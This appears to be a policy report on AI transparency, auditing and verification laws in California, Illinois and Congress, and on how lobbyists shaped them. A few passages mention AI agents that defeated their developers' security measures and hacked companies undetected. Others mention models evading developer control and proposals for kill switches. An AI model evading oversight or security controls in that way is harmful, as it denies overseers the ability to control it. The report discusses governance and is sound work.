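The first draft, in December 2025, was based on the view that no single technique is enough. It called for providers to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, and to add fingerprinting or logging where those fell short. The second draft, in March 2026, kept the first two layers and made fingerprinting and logging optional. Sellers of metadata tools and watermarks benefited from both drafts, while sellers of fingerprinting benefited more from the first. The drafts do not credit ideas to particular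 participants, so there is no way to tell whether any seller caused these outcomes. The table above gives a technical reason that is enough to justify two layers, since a watermark often survives a screenshot that destroys metadata.

Becker worked with EU lawmakers on the two regimes, according to *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026). In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026), the three chairs described the European marking rules as aligned with California's. That description is fair for hidden marks in images, video and audio. But Europe also covers text and requires visible disclosure of deepfakes, while California has since dropped even the option of a visible label.

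### Whether platforms keep and show the labels

Two tests by journalists in 2025 suggest that platforms are the weakest part of the labelling process. In October the Washington Post made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches C2PA data to its output, and uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look.

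The news outlet Indicator ran a larger test the same year, publishing 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. Google and Meta often missed content made with their own tools.

One video can't establish a failure rate, and Indicator's posts were not a random sample of what people upload. Both tests also took place before California's platform duties applied. But Google and Meta had the means to recognise their own output, and Google belongs to C2PA, so the lack of a common format cannot explain those failures. Even if a developer fully complies with California's act, the label can disappear once the content reaches a platform, so the platform duties that start in January are the part of the law most likely to change what people see.

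### One standard, or a standard its members sell

The argument for a single standard is practical. A platform that receives millions of files a day cannot run a different detector for every AI developer, and a small camera maker cannot persuade every platform to read a private format. C2PA publishes its specification, and companies outside the coalition can use it. Regulators can also prove a violation more easily when a law names a format than when it imposes a vague duty to be transparent.

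The argument against the clause is that it favours whichever specification is already popular. Platforms could ignore a better technique until it was "widely adopted", which would make it harder for the technique to become popular. SB 1000's preamble calls for legislation that is "technologically agnostic" and also for encouraging widely accepted standards. TechNet made a version of this argument in 2025, when it said C2PA's standards were unfinished and warned against fixing rigid requirements in law. Many of its members would have had to comply, so it had its own interest in making the argument.

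Besides the file format, C2PA's members control a list of approved certificate issuers, and verification tools may treat a signature from anyone else as unknown. The coalition can also revise its specification without approval from California's legislature or any other state official, and a revision could change what the law requires in practice. A European harmonised standard, by contrast, has no legal effect until the Commission approves it. C2PA's position is similar to that of IAB Europe, whose members depended on the answers that its consent format recorded.

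The 2026 amendments reduce the risk somewhat by accepting marks that are "interoperable" with an adopted specification as well as those that comply with it. A rival could qualify by making its marks readable by C2PA tools, though the clause for cameras still uses only the word "compliant". The wording also allows a developer to add a stronger private watermark to the standard record.

For now, the case for a common format is stronger, because platforms in the tests ignored marks they could already read, and a second format would add to the marks they ignore. The lock-in would become a real problem if C2PA's members used the certificate list to exclude competitors or let the specification fall behind the methods for removing marks. California could guard against both by having a state agency review the specification periodically, but neither of the 2026 bills requires this.

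## California's SB 813: a bill sponsored by a would-be certifier

The public record contains little about what provenance companies asked for while California wrote its AI labelling law. It contains much more about SB 813, because the bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, told the legislature it was one of the few organisations qualified to certify AI systems as safe, as the bill proposed. A certificate would have protected companies against injury lawsuits. Legislators had removed both the certificate and the protection by the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026.

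### Fathom and the idea of regulatory markets

Fathom, which works on AI policy, describes itself in *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025) as an independent, nonpartisan charity with philanthropic funding. A charity has no shareholders, but it can charge for its services, and the May 2025 version of SB 813 called for rules on disclosing income from certification. Fathom's position was therefore close to a vendor's.

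The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), a staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", or multistakeholder regulatory organization. That was the bill's original name for a private certifier, which later versions call an independent verification organization (IVO).

The bill's design resembles regulatory markets, an idea that the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, set out in 2019. They argued that governments move too slowly and know too little about AI to write detailed rules for it. Under their proposal, a government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy supervision from a licensed regulator of their choice. Competition would push the regulators to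 find cheaper and better methods. The government would measure the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that allowed standards to fall.

The government's role keeps certifiers from competing to be the most lenient, and the first version of SB 813 left out most of that role. The bill set no outcomes beyond "acceptable mitigation of risk". It did not require companies to sign up, so their main reason to do so was protection from lawsuits.

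### What the first version offered

SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). By March 26, 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney had replaced its whole text, as California legislators sometimes do.

1. A private organisation applies to the state's attorney general with a plan. The plan explains how it would audit AI systems, deal with risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and decide when a changed system needs a new certificate.
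2. The attorney general considers the applicant's staff, methods and independence from the AI industry, and then designates it or turns it down. The attorney general may not modify the plan.
3. The designated MRO certifies developers that take "heightened care" and follow best practices, and withdraws certificates from AI systems that no longer meet its requirements.
4. If a certified system injures someone or damages property, the certificate is a defence against the lawsuit, except where the claim is for intentional misconduct.
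5. The designation lasts three years. The attorney general can revoke it earlier on certain grounds, for example if the MRO "systematically" departs from its plan or a certified system causes "significant" harm.

Several of these terms favoured applicants. The bill set no threshold for independence. Each applicant would have audited its own board, funding and resources every year and reported the findings to the attorney general, who would also have had to designate at least one MRO. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise.

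Three advocacy groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity, objected in a joint letter that the attorney general might have to designate an applicant that did not meet even the bill's minimum requirements. They also doubted whether any organisation in the United States, except perhaps the sponsor, could meet the requirements.

As the bill's sponsor, Fathom very probably influenced this version. But the committee's staff did not record who drafted each clause, and the terms that suited Fathom would have suited any other applicant.

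### The argument over the lawsuit shield

The committee's staff liked the idea of outside experts checking developers, and thought the trust a certificate earned might be reward enough, but they objected to the defence. They imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable. The worst penalty in the bill would fall on the MRO, which could lose its designation.

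Staff thought a certificate would remove the financial reason that negligence law gives companies to keep looking for dangers. Developers would have little reason to do more than certification required, which staff called a "check-the-box" approach to safety. A company using a certified system might avoid examining it, since knowledge of a danger could help a victim show that the harm was intentional. Staff also expected MROs to compete for clients by lowering their standards.

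Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, argued that the defence was unnecessary because courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. A company certified against a good standard could use its certification in its favour, the group said, but victims should not lose their case because a standard was poor. The group's members had a financial interest in the lawsuits that the bill would have blocked, but the committee's staff, who did not, reached a similar conclusion.

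AI companies stood to gain most from the defence, but their trade groups opposed the bill too. TechNet wanted California to build on established standards bodies such as ISO, and complained that the MRO structure might leave industry underrepresented. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise to choose certifiers.

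Fathom had the support of 21 individuals and no other organisation at that stage. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed an open letter for the bill. The academics and civil society experts who wrote to the committee argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could write strong standards and remain accountable to the government. Their case for expert standards is reasonable, but it does not depend on shielding anyone from lawsuits. The better argument for the shield is that careless companies will stay out of a voluntary scheme unless they have some incentive to join.

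By January 2026 the bill no longer included the shield, and Fathom was defending the rest of the model. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) quotes Fathom's argument that IVOs could adjust their oversight as the technology changed, unlike "static regulatory regimes". Fathom compared IVOs to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (which writes US accounting rules), NIST's cybersecurity frameworks, and LEED (a certificate for environmentally friendly buildings).

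The comparisons to FASB and NIST do not answer the committee's worry about conflicts of interest, because FASB does not audit the companies that follow its rules and NIST is a government agency that does not certify anyone. LEED is closer, since the organisation behind it writes the standard and an affiliate charges for certificates, but a LEED certificate does not protect a builder from an injury lawsuit. Under the first version of SB 813, one organisation could have written the test, collected the fee and issued a certificate that a court had to respect. US accounting firms lost a similar combination of roles after Enron, when the PCAOB took over writing their audit standards.

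### How the text changed

At the April 29, 2025 hearing, McNerney accepted amendments that responded to these objections, and the committee passed the bill 10–0. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025) describes the amended May version. The table compares the first version, the May version, the draft that an Assembly committee considered in July 2026 (with the amendments the author had accepted), and the final law.

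| | March 2025 | May 2025 | July 2026 | Enacted, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates the private bodies | Attorney general | Attorney general | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | Government Operations Agency |
| What they do | Certify developers and AI systems | Certify AI systems | Assess systems against an advanced standard | Assess the risks of AI systems |
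| Who sets the standard | Each MRO, in a plan the state may not modify | The same, within minimum requirements set by the state | The commission | Each IVO proposes its methods to the agency |
| Checks on independence | Attorney general considers it; MRO audits itself | The same, plus state rules on conflicts of interest | Commission's criteria | Agency's criteria |
| Effect in an injury lawsuit | Full defence, except for intentional misconduct | Court presumes the developer took reasonable care | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | The same as July |

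The self-driving example shows what the last row means for a victim. Under the March version, the pedestrian's family would have lost against both companies unless they could prove intentional misconduct. Under the May version, the presumption would have protected only the developer, not the company running the cars, and the family could have overcome it with contrary evidence. Under the enacted law, the developer may tell the court about the audit, and the court decides how much weight it deserves.

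That is almost exactly what the consumer lawyers had asked for. Their influence on the first change, from a defence to a presumption, is well documented. They and the advocacy groups objected, and the committee recorded that the bill's author had agreed to the change in response to such concerns. The removal of the presumption is harder to explain. The appropriations committee held the bill on May 23, 2025, according to Plural Policy's record. It came back in January 2026 without the presumption, and the floor analysis from that month contains no explanation for the removal.

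The January version moved the choice of certifiers from the attorney general to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. IVOs would still have issued certificates, but these no longer had any stated effect in court. TechNet now complained, correctly, that the scheme lacked "clear incentives", because the main incentive had been the shield. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7.

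### What auditors and accountants gained in 2026

The 2025 versions of the bill offered little to ordinary audit firms. These firms could have worked as "security vendors", testing AI systems for an MRO or a developer, but the MRO would have certified the vendors as well as the AI. A firm such as Eticas, which audits algorithms, might have needed a competitor's approval to do its usual work.

In June 2026 McNerney rewrote the bill around auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes two tiers of standards. A "minimum compliance standard" would establish whether a system met state law, and any registered AI auditor could apply it. An "advanced safety standard" would identify systems that went well beyond the legal minimum. This second standard was meant for IVOs, which the committee's staff called "super-auditors". An ordinary audit firm could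 apply to become an IVO.

Eticas supported this version. The firm would have gained a public standard to audit against, direct access to the new role and a commission that had to consider frameworks written by auditors. It would also have faced a new risk, because the commission was to write procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresented their findings or had conflicts of interest. Other supporters included the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body that had recommended an AI council in 2024. Neither sells audits, so the bill's support extended beyond firms that would profit from it.

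The July amendments helped accountants more than specialist AI auditors. The June draft reserved one of the commission's seven seats for the president of the California Board of Accountancy, which regulates the profession. The amendments gave that seat to a practising accountant who "represents the accounting and auditing profession" and has experience of checking AI systems. The amended bill reserved no seat for AI auditors who are not accountants. The commission would also have had to align its work with existing audit standards where practicable, and accept reports that companies had already commissioned for similar purposes. A large accounting firm could then have sold one piece of work that satisfied several requirements.

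The amendments also changed what a minimum compliance audit would examine. The June draft referred to "minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, and security requirements". The July text referred instead to how effectively the system operated and the design of its "internal controls", the term that Sarbanes-Oxley made central to accountants' work. A later draft went back to safety requirements, but the last round of amendments again defined a compliance audit as one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems". A company can have good controls over a harmful product, so this wording makes checkbox compliance more likely.

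The committee attributed the July changes to "stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholders, and no accounting firm or professional body appears on its lists of supporters and opponents. Accountants' influence is therefore plausible but unproven. The origin of one small change is clearer. Encode, an AI advocacy group, asked for the legislature to appoint some of the commissioners, and the committee reported that McNerney agreed to two such appointments in response.

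Legislators dropped the whole commission later that summer, so none of these seats survived. The Chamber of Commerce had argued in July that seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for every use of AI. The result matches its request, though the bill's author may have had other reasons, such as the cost of a new public body. The final law does not name accountants among the groups that the agency should consult, but they kept the wording on internal controls, the alignment with existing audit standards and the reuse of earlier reports.

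### What the enacted law does

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), became chapter 179 of that year's statutes. It gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish the requirements for becoming an IVO, the criteria for choosing among applicants and the procedures for suspending IVOs for misconduct.

An applicant must show its qualifications and submit the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. Private experts still choose how to measure safety, as in Fathom's original model, but the state can now set its own criteria for judging them. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. TechNet and the Chamber had complained in 2025 that the bill left industry out.

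The independence rules are more specific than those in the first version. An IVO must be free of the assessed company's control. It may accept payment from that company at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. An IVO could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Sarbanes-Oxley bans auditors from selling advice to companies they audit. The law has no such ban for IVOs, although the agency could add one to its criteria.

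The law states that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying AI in California. CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, is therefore wrong about SB 813. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* accurately describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework". Companies could already hire outside testers, as CIO Dive noted when the governor signed the bill. The law adds a way to tell which testers the state considers competent.

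A company that refuses or fails an assessment does not violate SB 813. The bill can be enforced only against the IVOs, and the strongest penalty it mentions is the loss of their designation. The agency receives no dedicated money for checking them. Earlier versions included the power to charge applicants a fee, but the current one does not.

The public will also learn less than under the earlier versions. In May 2025 the bill required an annual report with the combined results of certification assessments, the fixes the MRO had ordered and whether developers had made them. Under the enacted law, an IVO's annual report covers its methods and any changes to its funding, governance or application. The report does not have to include findings about AI systems, and the IVO may redact trade secrets.

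One clause suits an organisation like Fathom particularly well. The law defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor but lets it register without auditing compliance with state law, so a body that only studies safety risks can qualify. There is no record of who asked for this clause, and it makes sense for any group of technical experts who do not want to do legal work.

It is unclear whether Fathom still wants to be designated. Legislative staff did not repeat the 2025 description in their analyses of January and July 2026, nor did they report that Fathom had dropped the plan. Fathom remained the sponsor after the lawsuit shield was removed, so its support for the model did not depend on the shield. In March 2026 its senior director, Lauren Wilson, also promoted a similar voluntary scheme to an Ohio House committee, according to a machine-written summary, Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren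 Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI* (2026). Fathom could profit from such laws if it became an IVO, but this record is just as consistent with a charity that believes in its proposal.

### The auditor register and the missing audits

SB 813 became law together with AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors, which BABL AI had supported and BSA had opposed as premature. AB 1405 had also been held up, and in July 2026 it was still on the Senate appropriations committee's suspense file, where the committee holds costly bills until it decides which to release. By then its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was working with McNerney. Her bill would supply the register and his the standards, and the June version of SB 813 was to take effect only if AB 1405 passed. Fathom supported both bills, according to CalMatters' *Fathom*.

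The final version of SB 813 no longer depends on AB 1405, but the two bills still cover different kinds of assessors. AB 1405 applies to auditors who check whether an AI system complies with state law, and SB 813 applies to organisations that assess risk, whether or not a law is involved.

The register has an obvious weakness, which is that someone has to order the audits. California had not enacted a single requirement for independent audits of AI by July 2026, according to the Assembly committee. Legislators had proposed several, and the committee's staff listed four bills that had contained one in an earlier version:

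| Bill | Subject | Audit clause in an earlier version | What happened to the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The most advanced AI models | Yearly outside audit of whether a large developer follows its own safety protocol, with the results sent to the attorney general | Became law in 2025 without the audits |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Regular outside audits, with a public summary | Became law in 2025 without the audits |
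| SB 503 | Biased AI in health care | Outside audits, with a public summary | Awaiting an Assembly vote in July 2026, without the audits |
| AB 1064 | Companion chatbots for children | Regular outside audits, with full access to documents | Vetoed in October 2025 |

These clauses would have raised auditors' income far more than a register would. If audit firms had much power in Sacramento, at least one of the clauses would probably have survived, though the committee's staff did not identify who had them removed. Three other bills with audit requirements were still moving in July. AB 1018 covers automated decisions, and AB 2023 and SB 1119 both cover companion chatbots.

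The committee based its explanation on a letter against AB 1405 from the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other technology trade groups. The groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and argued that auditors need recognised credentials, a duty of confidentiality and clear standards before anyone relies on their reports. Staff concluded that legislators' main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and how, not a lack of interest in audits.

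This reading is open to doubt. The trade groups made the argument in a letter opposing the bill that would have started to regulate auditors, and they represent companies that would have had to pay for the audits, so a better framework might not have won them over. Bauer-Kahan chairs the committee whose staff wrote the analysis, and her own bill would supply what the staff identified as missing. Even so, the complaint about standards is fair, since most auditors still build their own methods.

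Illinois passed a bill that year requiring large developers to hire outside auditors, and a draft bill in Congress would require the same nationally, through licensed IVOs. California had created the IVO role first but had not required anyone to use an IVO.

### The governor's order and the November recommendations

Newsom began to change that nine days after signing SB 813. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), dated September 18, brought the agency's deadline for publishing the IVO criteria forward by eight months, to May 1, 2027. It also set a December 1, 2027 deadline for work under another section of state law, apparently the one that sets up the auditor register.

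The order then asked the agency to study four changes to the state's AI safety laws, three of which would give IVOs compulsory work:

- Large frontier developers, meaning the companies that build the most advanced AI, would have to place IVOs inside their laboratories for regular audits.
- The safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that these companies must file would need independent verification.
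- Their models would need a "kill switch", and an IVO would check continually that it worked.
- Companies would have to report a wider range of incidents in which they lost control of an AI system.

Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of SB 1047, a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The bill would have required safeguards for powerful models and created a state body to oversee their developers. In 2025, Senate Judiciary Committee staff described SB 1047 as a floor for AI safety and the first version of SB 813, Fathom's proposal, as a ceiling.

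Compulsory work for IVOs would be worth far more to Fathom, or to any other future IVO, than the voluntary scheme. But the order bases the change of direction on recent reports of people trying to make biological weapons with AI and of AI agents that defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. Those incidents are enough to explain the governor's move, and nothing on record shows that Fathom or an audit firm proposed it.

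The agency's recommendations followed on November 18. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state should set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

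Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report. Its recommendations are much closer to regulatory markets than SB 813 was, since the state would decide what counts as safe and companies could no longer avoid the private verifiers.

The recommendations are still proposals. The legislature would have to pass any change to the state's AI safety laws, and Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign any resulting bill. Meanwhile, the agency will have to write its criteria for IVOs without knowing whether assessments will be voluntary or mandatory. SB 813 allows companies to pay the IVOs that assess them. That rule would matter much more if assessments became mandatory, because AI developers would then be paying their own inspectors unless legislators changed it.

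## Illinois and Congress: mandatory audits of frontier AI developers

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July, requires the largest AI developers to get an outside audit every year from 2028, but it sets up no licence or register for the auditors. Similar laws in California and New York do not require outside audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California created a way to approve AI assessors in 2026 but did not require anyone to hire them. In Congress, two texts by the same pair of representatives would require more than SB 315 does and override it.

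### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that trains one is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

From January 1, 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Examples include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

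The yearly audit works like this:

1. The developer chooses and pays an auditor, which must have experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of such models. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The developer gives the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. It may make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying.
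3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and disclosure, and describes any material deviations. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.
4. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

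### How enforceable the audit is

Officials can tell which companies the duty covers by checking their revenue and computing power. But a company that spends billions on training before it has much revenue is exempt from the audit, however capable its models are.

What counts as failing is less clear. A developer that hires no auditor plainly breaks the law, but the rules an auditor applies leave most of the substance, including the risk thresholds, to the developer. A company with lax thresholds could therefore pass an audit that a company with strict ones fails.

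Nobody in Illinois inspects the auditors the way the PCAOB inspects accounting firms. The act's penalties for bad audits fall only on developers, so an auditor that signs a careless report risks its reputation but not a fine.

The public would see more than it would have under Colorado's 2024 act, which kept assessments confidential. The weakness is that developers may redact trade secrets and security details, and the Illinois act entitles state officials only to the same redacted report the public sees. Its open-records exemption mentions unredacted reports in the state's possession, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, but no clause requires a developer to hand one over.

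The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. A developer violates the act if it fails to follow its own framework, so a frank audit report could supply much of the evidence for a lawsuit. Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on audits, warns that reports may become "roadmaps for regulators". This risk gives developers a reason to prefer auditors who write mild reports. The state should have money to run the scheme, because developers must share the cost of administering the act.

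### Who will write the audit standards

Auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the established name for the rules that the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, writes for audits of financial statements. These rules cover matters such as planning an audit, collecting evidence and staying independent, but they don't help an auditor judge whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen.

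Trade groups told California legislators in 2026 that AI auditing lacked clear standards, and opponents of the Illinois bill made the same complaint. According to anintent's blog post *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits*, NetChoice, which represents internet companies, testified that the bill created "an impossible compliance burden" because there were no recognised standards or certified auditors. Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reported that Chamber of Progress, another trade group, called the audit requirements "all liability and no standards".

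Both groups opposed the bill, but organisations with less at stake agree with them on this point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the audits in OpenAI's own proposal for a federal law depend on methods "that do not yet exist". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

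The Illinois act does not assign anyone to write the missing audit standards. The emergency management agency can recommend changes to the act in yearly reports starting in 2029, but it has no power under the act to issue audit rules. Whoever publishes a usable procedure before 2028 could therefore set the standard, whether that is an accounting body, a specialist testing firm or a developer. California is due to publish criteria for its own assessors by May 2027, and Illinois auditors could borrow those.

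Accounting firms have an advantage because the act uses much of their vocabulary, including a required assessment of "internal controls", and lets a firm without AI specialists meet the competence test by contracting some. If accountants write the standard, audits will probably focus on whether a company has documented its controls and followed them, because accountants already know how to test that. They could sell the same work to every client and subcontract technical evaluators. The ban on a financial interest may not exclude many accounting firms. In accounting, the phrase usually means shares or loans, not fees, so a firm that audits a developer's accounts could perhaps audit its safety framework too.

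The public would benefit somewhat, since accountants have long experience with evidence and independence rules. But the act would rely on a private text written for another purpose, as section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley did with the COSO framework. Nothing on record shows that accounting firms asked for the phrase, and a drafter might have chosen it simply to have auditors behave professionally.

### Two federal texts

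Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. This history suggests that the audits were partly a concession made to reach a deal on state laws, so they could have been included without any lobbying by auditors.

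*The Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license IVOs, private assessors like those in California's SB 813. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to hire an IVO to audit them twice a year. The IVO would check whether the developer complied with the law and whether the developer's framework was good enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Illinois requires auditors to check only compliance.

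On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would use two kinds of auditor. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its framework, and the auditor would not need a licence. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need both that audit and a licensed IVO. Because the test includes spending, the bill would cover some companies that Illinois does not.

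The clause on yearly audits copies Illinois's almost word for word, except that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". Leaving out the word "standards" weakens accountants' claim that the law refers to their rules. It also loosens the duty, since almost anything can count as an approach.

The government would set minimum requirements for IVOs, and each applicant would propose its own benchmarks. IVOs would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is substantive but hard to apply. An IVO might have to weigh likely medical discoveries against a small chance of mass deaths, and two competent IVOs could disagree.

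| | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the auditor | Nobody | CAISI | Nobody | A new under secretary at the Commerce Department |
| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer, by implication | Developer | Developer, by implication |
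| After a bad report | Developer publishes a redacted copy; attorney general may sue over violations | IVO may refer violations to federal or state attorneys general, and must do so if catastrophe is imminent | Developer publishes a redacted copy; attorneys general may seek up to $1 million a day for violations | Developer must respond within 14 days; IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours |

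Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time. This should discourage the private previews of findings that some professionals in *Trust and Transparency in AI* criticised. The IVO then gives a signed opinion on whether the developer's planned fixes are adequate. In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or use. Disobeying could bring fines of up to $10 million a day.

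The consequences are milder outside an emergency. The bill penalizes a developer for hiding information or failing to respond to a report, but not for rejecting the IVO's advice. The regulations could still require some fixes, and the government could order another assessment at any time.

The largest developers would have to hire an IVO starting one year after the government licensed the first one with room for clients. Like the software trigger that O'Keefe and Frazier propose, this delays a legal duty until the market offers a way to meet it. If no applicant qualified, the requirement would never take effect, and if only one did, all of these developers would have to hire it. Under the bill, GAO, Congress's audit agency, would report on the IVO market each year.

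### State laws and the bills' progress

For three years, the June draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects (disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting), but its ban has no end date. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. A state could argue that "new" exempts existing laws, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 315 and its California and New York counterparts among the laws the bill targets. California's voluntary scheme would probably survive because it puts no duties on developers.

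If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, the Illinois audits would never begin, and the federal ones would start by mid-2028. Illinois had planned for a milder arrangement, under which a developer can comply with SB 315 by meeting an equivalent federal law that requires outside audits at least as strict.

Neither federal text is law. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called overriding state laws a "non-starter".

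The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees and was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. There has been no sign of movement since. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

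### What the verifiers gained

Fathom (2026), the sponsor of California's SB 813, welcomed the FRONTIER Act the day it was introduced as the "most complete federal framework yet" for independent verification. The Act's licensing process closely resembles the one in the first version of SB 813. Fathom had promoted this model for more than a year, so it likely had some influence, but the Act's sponsors do not credit Fathom in their summaries.

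The federal texts would require developers to hire and pay IVOs, and would also protect IVOs from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would shield the certifier, whereas SB 813 originally shielded certified developers. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The June draft also contained an immunity, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of that text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

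The practical argument for the liability shield is that one claim after a catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor, and few would apply without protection. But the shield also removes most of the financial risk of careless work, leaving the loss of a licence as the main threat. Auditors who do the yearly compliance work, in Illinois or under the FRONTIER Act, get no such protection.

A smaller change also helped IVOs. Under the June draft, the government had to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to be too risky. The FRONTIER Act exempts an IVO that had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. The exemption also gives IVOs a reason to report problems frankly.

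The bill reduced the market for IVOs, however. Only very large developers, probably a handful of companies, would need one, while the June draft would have required one for every developer with more than $500 million in revenue.

### Whether developers' support weakened the audits

OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 315, while trade groups opposed it. A sceptic could say the companies supported it because it requires little of them. They write the framework, choose the auditor and redact the report, and the fines are small relative to their revenue. The audit would also be easier for large developers that already publish safety frameworks than for newcomers. And both companies want a single federal standard, which could replace the Illinois law before its audits start.

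California's SB 53 counts against this explanation. In 2025, legislators cut the bill's audit clause even though it had the same main weakness as the Illinois audit, which was that it held a company only to its own promises. Illinois also requires developers to publish a redacted report. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

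The comparison suggests that the companies' support did more to get the audits passed than to weaken them. But it covers only two states, a year apart, and growing alarm about AI could have produced the Illinois vote without the companies' help. Neither company is known to have asked for softer terms.

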